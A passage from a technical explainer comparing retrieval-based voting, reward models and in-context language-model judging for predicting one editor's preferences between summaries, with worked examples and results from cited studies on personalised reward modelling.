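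If training continues, the weights remain a sum of the recorded difference vectors, but the cases no longer count equally. Without context terms, case 2 has a multiplier of 0.506 in the second step and case 5 has 0.486, because the first step slightly lowered the model's probability for the editor's choice in case 2 and slightly raised it in case 5. In a fit with the penalty described above, each case's final multiplier is exactly 1 − pᵢ, the trained model's probability for the option the editor rejected.

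The one-step vote and the penalised fit count repeated evidence differently. Suppose the log contains only case 2 and the new pair is identical to it. The one-step vote gives A a lead of 0.25, and ten copies of the case raise that to 2.5, or a 92% chance of A. Under the penalised fit, the lead rises from 0.22 to 1.18, or 76%, because each additional copy counts for less once the model predicts it.

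Another difference is that nearest-neighbour retrieval chooses which past cases to use for each question, whereas a reward model sets each case's multiplier during training and uses it for all questions.

### Rewards built from similarity

A linear reward can't represent a preference for a medium length, because its score can only rise or fall as length increases. The same vote becomes more flexible if the program replaces the inner product with a kernel k that measures the similarity of two options. The score is then

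r(x) = Σ αᵢ [k(x, chosenᵢ) − k(x, rejectedᵢ)],

where αᵢ is the multiplier for case i. A summary scores highly if it resembles summaries the editor chose, and loses points if it resembles ones she rejected.

Subtracting r(B) from r(A) shows that this is still a vote. Case i contributes αᵢ times

k(A, chosenᵢ) + k(B, rejectedᵢ) − k(A, rejectedᵢ) − k(B, chosenᵢ),

which is the formula for the similarity of two pairs that the previous section took from Houlsby and colleagues. They concluded that fitting a hidden score for each option is equivalent to training a classifier on pairs with this kind of kernel. Their model uses the normal curve instead of the logistic function.

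A kernel reward can take many more shapes than a sum of two weighted features, but when the fit is suitably penalised, the best one is always a sum over the recorded options. Results called representer theorems prove this. *Representer Theorems for Metric and Preference Learning* (Morteza, 2023) proves one for the harder task of learning preferences and a measure of distance together.

In the earlier example about length, the editor chose 180 words over 90, 200 over 320 and 160 over 110, and now has to choose between 210 and 350. A linear reward on length predicts 350, because the recorded differences favour longer summaries by 20 words in total. With a Gaussian kernel 50 words wide and one training step instead, the 210-word summary scores 1.07 and the 350-word summary scores −0.41, which gives the 210-word summary an 81% chance of being chosen. This model has learned a preference for medium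 lengths without anyone specifying it.

### When a vote has no score behind it

The context-weighted vote also implies a score for each summary. For a technical article, the discounted difference vectors add up to (−0.90, 1.28), and these two numbers are the score's weights on brevity and depth. For news, the weights are (1.26, −0.80). The vote always favours the summary with the higher score, so the editor's employer could use this form of retrieval to rank twenty summaries of one article.

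Voting among only the nearest pairs doesn't guarantee such a ranking. Suppose the program ignores the kind of article and copies the single nearest case, and three summaries have these features:

| Summary | Brevity | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.6 |

A minus B is (0.2, −0.2), and the nearest case is case 3, so the program predicts that the person will prefer A, the briefer summary. B minus C is the same vector, so the program predicts B over C. But A minus C is (0.4, −0.4), which exactly matches case 6 when reversed, so the program predicts C, the deeper summary, over A. No scores can reproduce all three predictions, because A would have to score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A.

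The cycle arises because the larger difference retrieves a different past case. Weighting cases by a Gaussian function of the distance between difference vectors can also produce a cycle. To guarantee that the predictions are consistent with a single score for each option, the program has to apply the kernel to the options themselves, as in the formula for r(x).

### What a single score assumes

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the assumptions of the Bradley–Terry model and warns that real preferences often violate them. One assumption is transitivity, which means that if the editor is more likely to choose A than B, and B than C, she must also be more likely to choose A than C.

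The model also predicts how likely she is to choose one option over another. Suppose she chooses bulletins over narrative summaries 70% of the time, and narratives over question-and-answer summaries 70% of the time, so the odds are 7 to 3 in each comparison. Adding score differences multiplies the odds, so the model predicts odds of 49 to 9, or 84%, that she will choose bulletins over question-and-answer summaries. But she might actually choose bulletins only 70% of the time. Her preferences would still be transitive, but no set of scores would reproduce all three percentages.

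Another assumption is that the relative appeal of two options doesn't depend on what else is on the screen. This matters if the program starts showing three summaries at a time. Zhu and colleagues use the standard extension, the Plackett–Luce model, in which the chance of choosing an option is proportional to exp(r). If A and B have equal scores, each has a 50% chance. If the third summary is a copy of A with one comma moved, B's chance falls to 33% under the model. An editor would probably still choose B about half the time.

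These assumptions let the model predict choices between options that nobody has compared. Twenty summaries form 190 pairs, but the program needs only twenty scores to predict all of them. The model made the 84% prediction above without any comparison between bulletins and question-and-answer summaries. If her choices do follow the model, the program needs far fewer recorded choices, which helps someone with a short log.

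The same ability creates a risk when the program picks the highest-scoring summary from many candidates, because an option that the log covers poorly can score highly by mistake. Zhu and colleagues construct problems in which the option with the highest fitted score remains worse than the best option by a fixed amount on average, however many comparisons the program has. They show that lowering the scores of poorly covered options avoids this if the log covers the good options well enough.

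### What the fit recovers when the model is false

Most training assumes that the Bradley–Terry model is true. Pukdee and colleagues prove that when it isn't, the program, given unlimited data, finds the scores whose predicted probabilities are closest on average to the rater's true ones. They measure closeness by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The average weights each pair by how often it appears in the log.

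If the editor truly prefers one style to the other 70% of the time in each of the three comparisons, and each comparison is equally common in the log, the best-fitting reward model predicts 64%, 64% and 76%. More data of the same kind would not correct these errors.

Changing which comparisons the log contains changes what a reward model learns, and can even reverse a prediction. Suppose the editor always chooses the briefer summary for news and the deeper one for technical articles, and every comparison has the same difference in brevity and depth. If 75% of the log is news and the rest is technical articles, a model without context terms gives the briefer summary a 75% chance of being chosen for any article. If only 25% is news, that chance falls to 25%. Her preferences are the same in both logs, so the difference comes entirely from the mix of articles.

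Pukdee and colleagues also identify a way of collecting data that guarantees the Bradley–Terry form. For each context, one process generates the preferred options and another independently generates the rejected ones. An option's score is then the logarithm of the ratio of its frequency among the preferred options to its frequency among the rejected ones. A kind of summary that appears three times as often among the preferred options would score log 3, or about 1.1. A developer can collect data this way by using separate generators for good and bad answers. The editor's log wasn't collected this way, since she sees two summaries and her choice determines which one is preferred.

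Even when the model is true, the program has to estimate the scores from a limited number of choices. How difficult this is depends on the margin and the connectivity. The margin is the true difference between two scores. When it is small, a small estimation error can reverse the order of the two options. Connectivity measures how well the recorded comparisons link the options together. For a linear reward, it depends on the direction in which the recorded pairs vary least. In the six cases, brevity and depth rise together in that direction, and the weights grew without limit along it.

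Pukdee and colleagues tested both ideas without human choices, using 16 artificial items whose true scores they knew. Spacing the scores evenly, without changing their order, made the learned model more accurate, especially when it had few comparisons. The model was reliably inaccurate when connectivity was low, but high connectivity didn't guarantee good accuracy. Pukdee and colleagues acknowledge that the true scores, and therefore the margins, are unknown in practice.

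### Borrowing features from other raters

The editor's log is too short to teach a neural network which properties of a summary matter. The network can learn those properties from other people's choices while leaving open how much she cares about each. *Personalised reward models* do this with one part that all raters share and a small part for each rater.

Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, use the score

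r(x) = w·φ(x).

A neural network computes the *reward features* φ(x), and each rater has their own weights w. The training data identify which rater made each choice, and the program learns the features and everyone's weights together. For a new rater, it freezes the features and fits only the weights, using the same log-likelihood as for the six cases. With 32 features, the program fits 32 numbers to the editor's log, while the network's billions of parameters stay fixed.

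Such a split works only if the shared features capture how people differ. Barreto and colleagues show that collecting more choices from the same raters can't remove all the error, because a small group may not represent everyone else. For a fixed number of choices, their error bound is lowest when each choice comes from a different randomly drawn rater.

The main experiment used simulated raters. Each rater liked or disliked each of 13 measurable properties of a chatbot's reply, such as its length or its number of adverbs, and always chose accordingly. The model was not given these properties and had to learn its own features. Given ten choices from a new rater, it correctly predicted about 70% of that rater's other choices.

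Barreto and colleagues also took an ordinary reward model, trained without data on who made each choice, and refitted its last layer to each new rater. The refitted model did no better than the unadapted one. This suggests that training on pooled choices discards the features that distinguish one person from another. If so, the editor's employer couldn't just take a general reward model's embedding and fit her weights to it.

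However, the simulated raters suited the method because they made no mistakes and their preferences were a weighted sum of properties that all raters shared, which is the form the model assumes. In a second experiment, published reward models replaced the simulated raters, and the method matched or beat the baselines in most cases. Those models had learned from groups of people, so neither experiment tested the method on an individual person's choices.

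### Borrowing a starting point

A program can also start from borrowed weights. Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) call their version Meta Reward Modeling in *One Adapts to Any*. They use the same formula as Barreto and colleagues, with only two shared features in the main experiments, but train the model specifically to adapt quickly.

Training has an inner and an outer loop. In the inner loop, the program adjusts the shared starting weights using a small part of one rater's choices, then tests the adjusted weights on the rest. The outer loop changes the starting weights and the shared features to improve the predictions in these tests, and the process repeats with other raters. Raters whose choices the adapted model still predicts badly count for more in the outer loop, which prevents the majority from dominating the starting weights.

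The experiments use one adjustment step per rater, so the connection with voting is especially close. After one plain gradient step, the score is the one from the starting weights plus a vote among the rater's own cases, in which each case counts in proportion to 1 − pᵢ. Suppose the starting weights are 1 for brevity and 0 for depth. They give the editor's choice in case 2 a 62% chance, so that case has a multiplier of 0.38. They give her choice in case 4 only 38%, so that case has a multiplier of 0.62. The choices that depart most from the general pattern have the most influence. (Cai and colleagues used an optimiser that rescales each weight's step, so the match with their experiments isn't exact.)

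The test of Meta Reward Modeling used PRISM, a collection of real people's judgments of chatbot replies, and covered 1,287 people with an average of six conversations each. A single Bradley–Terry model for everyone correctly predicted 64.4% of choices, and Meta Reward Modeling predicted 65.3%. Part of that small gain came from a newer pretrained model. With the older one, which most of the competing methods used, Meta Reward Modeling scored 64.9%.

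The starting point nevertheless mattered, because each person had made so few choices. When Cai and colleagues trained each rater's weights separately, without a good starting point, accuracy fell to 63.1%, below that of the single model for everyone. Removing the extra emphasis on difficult raters lowered accuracy by only about 0.3 percentage points.

Both methods produce one set of weights for each rater, without indicating how uncertain those weights are. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) instead represents each rater by a probability distribution. A network estimates the rater's tastes from each recorded choice, along with the uncertainty of each estimate, then combines the estimates, giving the more certain ones more influence. The program compares the combined estimate with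 a set of shared preference styles and gives the closest styles the largest weights.

In their formula, the combined uncertainty always shrinks as the program adds cases, even if the cases contradict each other. Contradictory choices instead place the rater between styles, dividing the weight among them. During training, the model becomes less confident about a pair when the styles disagree. If a style with weight 0.7 favours A by 2 points and a style with weight 0.3 favours B by 1 point, the average lead for A is 1.1. The ordinary Bradley–Terry formula would then give A a 75% chance of being chosen, while theirs gives about 70%.

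## Can a language model judge from a person's past choices?

The methods that borrow features or starting weights must first train on many other people's recorded choices. A language model has already learned a great deal about how people judge text, so a program can use one without further training. The program puts some of the editor's cases into the model's prompt, adds the new article with its two summaries, and asks which summary she would pick. This method, called *in-context judging*, is a form of retrieval in which the program selects the cases and the language model's answer replaces a vote among them.

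### What the language model adds and what it hides

A language model works on the text of the summaries, so nobody has to choose features. If the editor always picks the summary that includes the police's denial, and the prompt contains ten such cases in full, the model may predict that she will pick the one with the denial again. The prompt can also include her reasons, such as "The short one left out the denial." A program that compares difference vectors can't use that comment, but a language model can apply it to an article about a bank that denies fraud.

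The drawback is that nobody can see how much each case counted, whereas in the six-case vote anyone could check that case 4 contributed exactly −0.55. If the language model's prediction is wrong, the editor's employer can read the cases in the prompt but can't tell whether the model relied on them or on its general knowledge. He could ask the model for an explanation, but that would also be generated text and might not describe how the model made the prediction.

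Irrelevant details can also affect a language model's predictions. *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* (Ignatev, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that predictions depend on the order and format of the examples as well as their content. A nearest-neighbour vote doesn't depend on the order of the log. The order of summaries A and B can matter too, unless the program averages the answers for both orders.

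### How much a few examples help

The study by He and colleagues tested in-context judging. It covered 4,200 judgments, and ten of the 32 annotators did both tasks.

For each pair, the model first answered whether the annotator had any preference and, if so, then answered which reply they preferred. For each question, the program drew one, two, four or eight of the annotator's cases at random, balancing them as far as possible. For the first question, for example, it tried to include as many neutral answers as preferences. The program did not look for cases similar to the new pair, so this tested the language model's judgment without the usual retrieval step.

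He and colleagues tried four language models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and Amazon Nova Premier. They also varied what accompanied each example, for 64 combinations in all. The average accuracy for each number of examples, across all other settings, was as follows:

| Examples per question | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.2% | 49.6% |
| 1 | 44.4% | 49.1% |
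| 2 | 47.2% | 51.1% |
| 4 | 50.0% | 51.9% |
| 8 | 50.3% | 51.9% |

Giving the model one example worked slightly worse than giving it none, and eight examples worked barely better than four. For the editor, this would mean leaving most of her three hundred cases out of the prompt. The plateau may be partly due to choosing examples at random, since eight random cases may include nothing relevant to the new question.

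The kind of information in the prompt mattered more than the number of examples. Some prompts included a log of the annotator's mouse movements, clicks and scrolling. Others included a spoken explanation that the annotator recorded while watching a replay of their session. With judgments alone, average accuracy was 48.9% on harmlessness and 50.1% on helpfulness. Adding the explanations raised them to 50.5% and 53.7%, although only the gain on helpfulness was statistically significant. Adding the logs lowered them to 45.7% and 49.2%.

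Of the 64 combinations they tested, He and colleagues recommend Claude 3.5 Sonnet with eight examples and explanations. It beat the same model without examples by 9.9 points on harmlessness, the largest gain in the study, and by 5.8 points on helpfulness. However, they chose it after seeing the scores on the held-out pairs. When they corrected for the number of comparisons, only three combinations on harmlessness, and none on helpfulness, were significantly better than the same model without examples. The gain with a new group of annotators would therefore probably be smaller than 9.9 points.

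Explaining choices also takes time. An annotator needed just under a minute to judge a pair and about five minutes to explain the judgment. At that rate, the editor would spend about 24 hours explaining all three hundred choices. Explaining sixteen, the most that any one prediction in the study could use, would take less than an hour and a half. As He and colleagues caution, people may partly rationalise their choices when they explain them afterwards, though an explanation can improve predictions without being an accurate account of the original decision.

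### Personal taste or a habit of answering

In the control experiment, accuracy was lower with another annotator's examples than with the annotator's own. On harmlessness, this gap appeared only with more than one example. Accuracy with one example was 44.3% using the annotator's own and 44.5% using someone else's, but with eight it was 50.1% and 46.0%. He and colleagues take this growth as a sign of real personalisation. On helpfulness, however, the gap barely grew, from 4.0 points with one example to 4.2 with eight.

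Some of this personal information may concern how people use the "neutral" button. Without examples, the four models answered "neutral" on only 1% to 2% of the harmlessness pairs, compared with 43.9% for the annotators. Personal examples raised the models' rate to between 10% and 20%. The effect could be large for an individual. Without examples, the models matched only 5% to 18% of one annotator's harmlessness judgments, as one would expect if this person nearly always answered "neutral". With four examples, average accuracy for this person was 77.5%.

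With eight examples it fell back to 60.7%. He and colleagues drew the examples only once for each annotator and condition, so a swing like this may be due to which examples they happened to draw.

The own-majority baseline uses only such habits, and the average of all 64 combinations didn't beat it significantly. The recommended combination scored about eight points above the baseline on harmlessness and nine on helpfulness, but the way He and colleagues selected it inflates its scores here too. The editor has no neutral button, so all of a model's advantage in judging for her would have to come from what she likes about the summaries.

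A harder test uses only the pairs on which an annotator disagreed with the majority of the three people who judged them, about a fifth of the total. The models predicted the annotator's label on 36.7% of these pairs for harmlessness and 36.0% for helpfulness. This is only slightly better than guessing at random among three labels, which would score 33.3%, though He and colleagues point out that always predicting the majority's label would score zero. The evidence is somewhat stronger for the pairs on which a model also departed from the majority. On those, it chose the annotator's own label 62% to 63% of the time, when chance would give 50%.

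Accuracy was lower for annotators who often disagreed with the others. In-context judging therefore worked worst for the people who have the most to gain from a personal model, because a general model is least able to predict their choices. Newer models have since replaced all four language models and may make better use of the same examples.

### Selecting similar cases for the prompt

If random examples are often irrelevant, retrieving similar ones should help. Ignatev and colleagues tested this in a 2025 competition on predicting how individual annotators label single items, for example, whether they would call a social media reply ironic. They gave GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 3.5 and Llama 3.1 70B ten of an annotator's earlier labels.

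One version of their program selected the ten by similarity, using sentence embeddings. To avoid ten near-copies of the same item, it added examples one at a time, each time taking the one with the highest value of

0.7 × (similarity to the new item) − 0.3 × (greatest similarity to any example already selected).

The other version ignored similarity and sampled examples so that each label appeared about as often as it did in the annotator's record. The two methods' errors never differed by more than about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. On irony, GPT-4o's error rate was 29.4% with similar examples and 30.0% with the other sample, compared with 31.6% for always predicting the most frequent label. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, the error rate was slightly higher with similar examples, at 26% compared with 25% for the other sample.

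Ignatev and colleagues suggest that embeddings mostly match topic and wording, while annotators may follow rules that have little to do with either. For example, the articles most similar to a report on a bank robbery are other robbery reports, but if the editor's rule is to keep the accused person's denial, a case about a politician accused of fraud might be more informative. They also note that some annotators had labelled too few items for a search to find similar ones.

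A language model can also learn to use such examples better. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025), an overview of the competition, describes Opt-ICL, an entry by Sorensen and Choi. They first trained a language model on more than 40 datasets in which people disagree, then on the competition's data, with annotators' earlier labels in the prompt.

*EpiPersona* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) provides a more direct test of choices between two options, with real people. It used PRISM and Arena, where users compare replies from two anonymous chatbots. Two language models predicted each person's choices with no history or with one, three or five similar past interactions in the prompt.

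| Judge and dataset | No history | 1 case | 3 cases | 5 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, PRISM | 56.3% | 54.4% | 56.3% | 56.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, PRISM | 55.9% | 55.8% | 56.4% | 56.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, Arena | 64.4% | 59.7% | 62.0% | 62.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, Arena | 64.2% | 59.3% | 63.1% | 64.1% |

The retrieved cases did not clearly help. The largest gain was half a point on PRISM, where the margin of error is more than one point. On Arena, every version with retrieved cases scored below the judge without history, but the margin of error there is about four points, so most of these losses could be chance. Scores fell most when the judge was given a single case, as in the study by He and colleagues, possibly because a lone example influences the judge too much, whatever it is about.

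These judges are much larger than a typical reward model but weaker than the best current language models, which might predict the person's preferences more accurately from the same cases.

### Replacing the cases with a description of the person

The program can also summarise the person's choices and put the summary in the prompt. When Zhang and colleagues had various language models write such summaries, the judge's accuracy on PRISM was 0.5 to 2.5 points higher than without any history. On Arena, most of the summaries lowered accuracy.

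EpiPersona writes a new description of the person's preferences for each conversation. A network first turns the person's recorded choices into vectors meant to capture the reasons behind them. It replaces each vector with the nearest entry in a limited list shared by everyone, which is supposed to keep lasting traits and discard the details of particular conversations. A language model then uses these entries and the current conversation to describe what the person would want in it. The judge uses this description to choose between the two replies.

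With EpiPersona's descriptions, the two judges scored 59.4% and 59.2% on PRISM, about three points more than without any history. They scored 66.1% and 65.0% on Arena, but the gains there are smaller than the margin of error. The method needs training on other people's choices, so the editor's employer couldn't build it from her log alone.

EpiPersona and two methods that summarise a person's history were all more accurate when the current conversation resembled the recorded ones. When it didn't, EpiPersona's accuracy fell by about 4 points, and the other two methods' accuracy fell by about 14 and 18. Summarising a person's history therefore doesn't remove the need for relevant recorded conversations.

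Descriptions make part of the judgment visible. *P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to describe the person, turn the description into a list of weighted criteria, and score both replies against the list. For the editor, the list might give most of the weight to including every party's response and the rest to length. She could read it and object, but it wouldn't show which of her cases had led to those weights. Training rewards the model for predicting the right reply and for producing criteria that match the ones the person has stated. P-GenRM improved on earlier methods by an average of 2.31%, and gained about 3% more by averaging several sets of criteria and adding scores based on similar people's preferences.

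### Swapping the chosen and rejected options

A judge that uses the recorded choices should change its predictions when those choices change. If someone swapped "chosen" and "rejected" in every case in the editor's log, a nearest-neighbour vote would reverse every prediction except ties.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Using Context Is Not Enough*, ran this kind of test on small reward models based on Qwen2.5-0.5B and Llama3.2-1B. They had trained the models to predict a user's choices by reading four of that user's cases before scoring a reply. For the test, they swapped the labels in some or all of the four cases without changing any text. The users were artificial and chose by known rules, so Wang and colleagues could work out what each swap implied. They kept only the swaps after which every user who fitted the new labels would prefer the other reply. A perfect judge would have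 changed every prediction that had been correct before the swap, but these models changed only 14.05% of them.

The models did make some use of the examples. On one dataset, the examples raised the Qwen model's accuracy on its training data from 48.44% to 97.06%. But it scored only 53.33% on new questions, so what it had learned barely carried over. Wang and colleagues suspect that the models relied on shortcuts in the text, such as which questions the user had asked before, and failed to connect the labels with the replies.

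They also tried adding an instruction that explained the labels and told the model to compare the chosen and rejected replies. On one dataset, the share of changed predictions rose from 6.83% to 8.98%. On another, it fell from 20.82% to 8.17%, and accuracy fell as well.

Large language models may not fail in the same way, since the ones tested here had about half a billion and one billion parameters. A judge with accuracy near 50% has also learned little about the user, so many of its correct predictions are lucky guesses, and there is no reason to expect those to change with the labels. Ignatev and colleagues saw signs that larger models do use the labels. One of their annotators gave the score 0 unusually often on a scale from −5 to +5. The models also tended to predict 0 often for that annotator, and never predicted it for two others who rarely used it.

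But that is evidence about how often a person gives each label, and a model can copy that habit without learning what the person likes. The control experiment by He and colleagues doesn't rule this out, because using another annotator's examples changed the pairs as well as the labels. Swapping only the labels in their prompts would be an easy way to test for it, and the editor's employer could run the same test on her log before trusting an in-context judge.

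### Writing the choices into the model's weights

Wang and colleagues propose using a reward model instead of the language model to judge. Their method, *preference-aligned test-time training* (P-TTT), uses the recorded cases to adjust a small part of the reward model just before it scores a new pair.

The reward model is a language model whose last step multiplies its internal state by a list of weights, w, to produce a score. Its layers contain matrices that transform one list of numbers into another. One of these matrices, W, receives the list φ(x), where x is a reply together with its prompt. The numbers in φ(x) serve as learned features of the reply. For each user, P-TTT starts from the shared matrix and takes the following steps.

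1. The model reads the chosen and rejected replies of each recorded case separately, and the program takes φ for each at the last token, when the model has processed the whole reply.
2. It subtracts one from the other to get a difference vector, vᵢ = φ(chosenᵢ) − φ(rejectedᵢ).
3. It changes the matrix to W + η u vᵢᵀ, where η is the step size and u is a direction computed from w. When u points the same way as w, this raises the score of replies that resemble the chosen one and lowers the score of those that resemble the rejected one.
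4. After doing this for all the cases, it removes them from the prompt and scores the two new replies with the adjusted matrix.

The changes add up, so the final matrix differs from the shared one by η u Σ vᵢᵀ. For a new pair with difference d = φ(A) − φ(B), this changes A's lead by

η (w·u) Σ vᵢ·d.

The sum is the same inner-product vote that a linear reward model gets from its first training step. P-TTT adds it to the shared model's prediction.

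Suppose the features are just brevity and depth, and η(w·u) is ½. The editor's three technical cases contributed −1.35 to the vote on the new technical article, so they lower A's lead by 0.675. If the shared model gives A a lead of 0.3, the total is −0.375, which means a 41% chance that the editor prefers A. If all the labels are swapped, the cases raise A's lead by 0.675 instead, and the chance rises to 73%.

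Wang and colleagues prove that swapping every label always reverses the correction in this way, but the swap doesn't always reverse the prediction. If the shared model gave A a lead of 1, A would stay ahead with either set of labels because the correction is too small to overcome that lead. In their swap test, P-TTT changed 77.81% of its initially correct predictions, compared with 14.05% for in-context judging.

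The formula also makes the calculation visible again, because each case contributes a number that the program can display. The order of the cases makes no difference. But the proof covers only a model with a single adjusted layer. The tested models have one adjusted layer in every six, and the later layers work on the output of the earlier ones, so the contributions don't add up exactly.

The update, like the one-step vote, counts ten copies of a case ten times. This could be a problem for the editor if her log contains many nearly identical choices.

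A plain vote works well only if the features make the right cases similar, so Wang and colleagues train the whole network in advance on many users' choices. For each training example, the program adjusts the matrix using one user's cases, then predicts another of that user's choices. Training changes the shared weights to make these predictions more accurate, so the network learns features, and with them a measure of similarity, that suit this vote.

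### How well the adjusted model predicts

The experiments used three datasets of artificial users, with four recorded cases for each prediction. In UF-P-2, one type of user always prefers the reply rated higher for helpfulness, and the other always prefers the one rated higher for honesty. UF-P-4 adds a third type, who goes by truthfulness, and a fourth, who goes by how well the reply follows instructions. In PersonalLLM, each user's preferences are a different weighted combination of ten existing reward models. The results below are for Qwen2.5-0.5B.

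| Method | UF-P-2 | UF-P-4 | PersonalLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reward model for everyone | 49.88% | 58.35% | 48.83% |
| In-context judging | 53.33% | 60.46% | 51.05% |
| Meta Reward Modeling | 69.55% | 59.40% | 58.23% |
| P-TTT | 75.40% | 64.00% | 61.27% |

With Llama3.2-1B, P-TTT scored 74.48%, 64.60% and 62.50%, again the highest on all three. When Wang and colleagues replaced the chosen-minus-rejected update with one designed for predicting the next word, the Qwen model's accuracy on UF-P-2 fell to 50.12%. Both updates adjusted the weights from the same cases, so the gain depends on how the method uses the choices. P-TTT was also 1.7 to 1.8 times as fast as in-context judging, because the model doesn't have to process the cases again for each new reply.

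UF-P-2 is an unusually easy test of personalisation. The same two types of user appear in training and testing, so the four cases only have to show which type the current user is. No such list of types exists for the editor. The advantage over in-context judging was 22 points on UF-P-2 but only 3.5 points on UF-P-4.

Gains on artificial users may also disappear with real ones. Meta Reward Modeling, Cai and colleagues' method for learning a good starting point for each rater, beat the shared reward model by almost 20 points on UF-P-2. Zhang and colleagues tested the same method on PRISM with people who weren't in the training data. With one base language model, it scored 0.9 points below an ordinary Bradley–Terry model, and with another it scored the same. P-TTT may do better with real people, but its results so far come from artificial users who follow a fixed formula and never make mistakes.

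## Which method needs fewer recorded choices?

In theory, a reward model needs fewer recorded choices than retrieval if its formula fits the rater's preferences, because every choice then helps to estimate the same few weights. Retrieval relies mostly on choices made in cases similar to the new one.

No published study seems to have directly tested which method needs fewer recorded choices. A direct test would run a plain nearest-neighbour vote and a fitted reward model on one real person's comparisons and report both accuracies as the record grows. The 1997 study by Branting and Broos compared stored pairs with perceptrons but used simulated preferences, and the rest of the evidence is indirect.

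### The closest comparison

Dong and colleagues tested two methods that use the choices of one user at a time. The first trained a separate reward model for each user, starting from a language model with seven billion parameters. The second found the user's three recorded prompts most similar to the new one and gave them, with their chosen and rejected replies, to a language model, which then predicted the user's choice. The table shows the accuracy of both methods and of three others that draw on other people's choices. The three figures in each cell are for 1,000 training choices, 10,000 training choices and the largest record (100,000 for PersonalLLM, 35,000 for Reddit and 50,000 for P-SOUPS).

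| Method | PersonalLLM (simulated) | Reddit summaries (real) | P-SOUPS (simulated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval with a language model as judge | 50, 49, 51% | 48, 49, 49% | 50, 50, 48% |
| Separate reward model per user | 74, 81, 86% | 56, 61, 62% | 74, 79, 80% |
| One reward model for everyone | 68, 73, 74% | 59, 60, 64% | 50, 50, 49% |
| Personalised reward model | 74, 82, 88% | 57, 66, 68% | 55, 83, 86% |
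| Ready-made reward model, no fitting | 62% | 65% | 51% |

Retrieval did no better than chance, even with a hundred times as many cases to search. A larger record should contain closer neighbours, so the problem probably arose after the search. Dong and colleagues think the judge model was too small to pick up a user's preferences from examples. A vote among the same cases might have done better, but this is uncertain because the search compared only the prompts and ignored how the replies differed.

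The separate reward models also predicted real people's choices poorly. With 1,000 choices they reached 56% accuracy, and with 35,000 they were still less accurate than the ready-made model, which used none of the annotators' choices. The editor's log has only 300 choices, so fitting a large network to it from scratch would be a bad idea.

### How fast the error shrinks

By contrast, the bound from Zhu and colleagues implies that the squared error of a reward model with a few weights falls roughly as d/n, where d is the number of features and n the number of choices, if the reward is in fact linear in those features. Doubling the number of choices therefore roughly halves the squared error, regardless of the number of features.

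The constant in front of d/n can be large. In their bound, it depends on the maximum allowed score, and raising that maximum from 1 to 3 makes the bound on the squared error about 19 times as large. The bound grows because when one summary scores far above the other, the editor's choice is almost certain, so it gives little information about the size of the gap.

The rate for nearest neighbours follows from conditions that Chen and Shah set out. Let ε be the acceptable error in the program's estimate of the chance that she chooses A.

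1. To average out her mistakes, the program needs a number of neighbours proportional to at least 1/ε².
2. All of them must be so close to the new question that her true chance of choosing A differs by no more than about ε. If that chance changes at a limited rate, the permitted distance is proportional to ε.
3. If the cases are spread evenly over d features, the share of them within that distance is proportional to ε^d.

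Therefore n·ε^d must reach 1/ε², so the log size n must grow as 1/ε^(d+2). The squared error then falls as n^(−2/(d+2)), the standard worst-case rate for a smooth target. The next table shows how many times longer the log must become to halve the squared error.

| Number of features | Correct linear reward | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2.8 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 5 | 2 | 11 |
| 10 | 2 | 64 |
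| 20 | 2 | 2,048 |

Doubling the editor's log from three hundred choices to six hundred would halve the squared error of a linear reward model with ten features, if the linear form is correct. It would cut the nearest-neighbour estimate's squared error by only 11%. That reduction would be even smaller if the program compared the features of both summaries instead of their differences, because each pair would then have twenty features instead of ten.

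These rates describe errors in an estimated probability, which matter less when the program only has to predict which option the editor will choose. If she would choose A 90% of the time, an estimate of 60% still leads the program to predict A. Chen and Shah also cite a 1967 result by Cover and Hart that, with unlimited data, nearest-neighbour prediction errs at most twice as often as the best possible predictor. Suppose the editor presses the wrong button 10% of the time. A perfect predictor would miss 10% of her recorded choices, while copying her choice in the nearest past case would miss 18%, because it fails whenever exactly one of the two choices, old or new, is a mistake.

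### Why the rates don't settle the question

The d/n rate holds only if the reward has the right form, and Pukdee and colleagues showed that more data doesn't correct a wrong form. For example, a model without context terms, trained on the earlier log that was 75% news, would get every technical article wrong.

Retrieval within the same kind of article could beat that model after a dozen cases. About three of them would be technical, and with a noise rate of 10%, the majority choice among those three would be right 97% of the time. But a reward model with context terms would also learn the difference quickly. Both methods require someone to have recorded the kind of article and let the method use it. Doing so could reduce the number of choices needed by more than choosing between retrieval and a reward model would.

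Retrieval can also need fewer recorded choices than the number of features suggests. Chen and Shah's results require enough cases near the new question, and real cases may vary in only a few directions. If ten features of a summary all rise and fall with its length, the cases lie close to a line, so a new case has plenty of neighbours. Chen and Shah also describe results for data that form well-separated clusters, where the number of cases needed depends on the number of clusters and how noisy the data is. Retrieval would therefore work well for an editor whose articles fall into four kinds and who has one settled habit for each.

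A reward model has an advantage only if it shares weights between options. According to *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024), estimating a separate score for each of N options from random pairs takes at least on the order of N log N comparisons. That is practical for Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of language models, which had 1.7 million comparisons of 130 models. The editor's three hundred comparisons involve six hundred summaries, and N log N for six hundred is about 3,800. Even with that many comparisons, the scores would be useless for new summaries, which have never been compared with anything.

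Features learned from other people also change how many choices each method needs. Meta Reward Modeling leaves only two weights to fit for each rater, so d is 2. A retrieval program could search for neighbours using the same two features. Halving its squared error would then take four times as many cases, compared with twice as many for the reward model, so most of the theoretical gap between the methods would disappear. A direct comparison could show whether it also disappears in practice.

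### How much a new rater's own choices add

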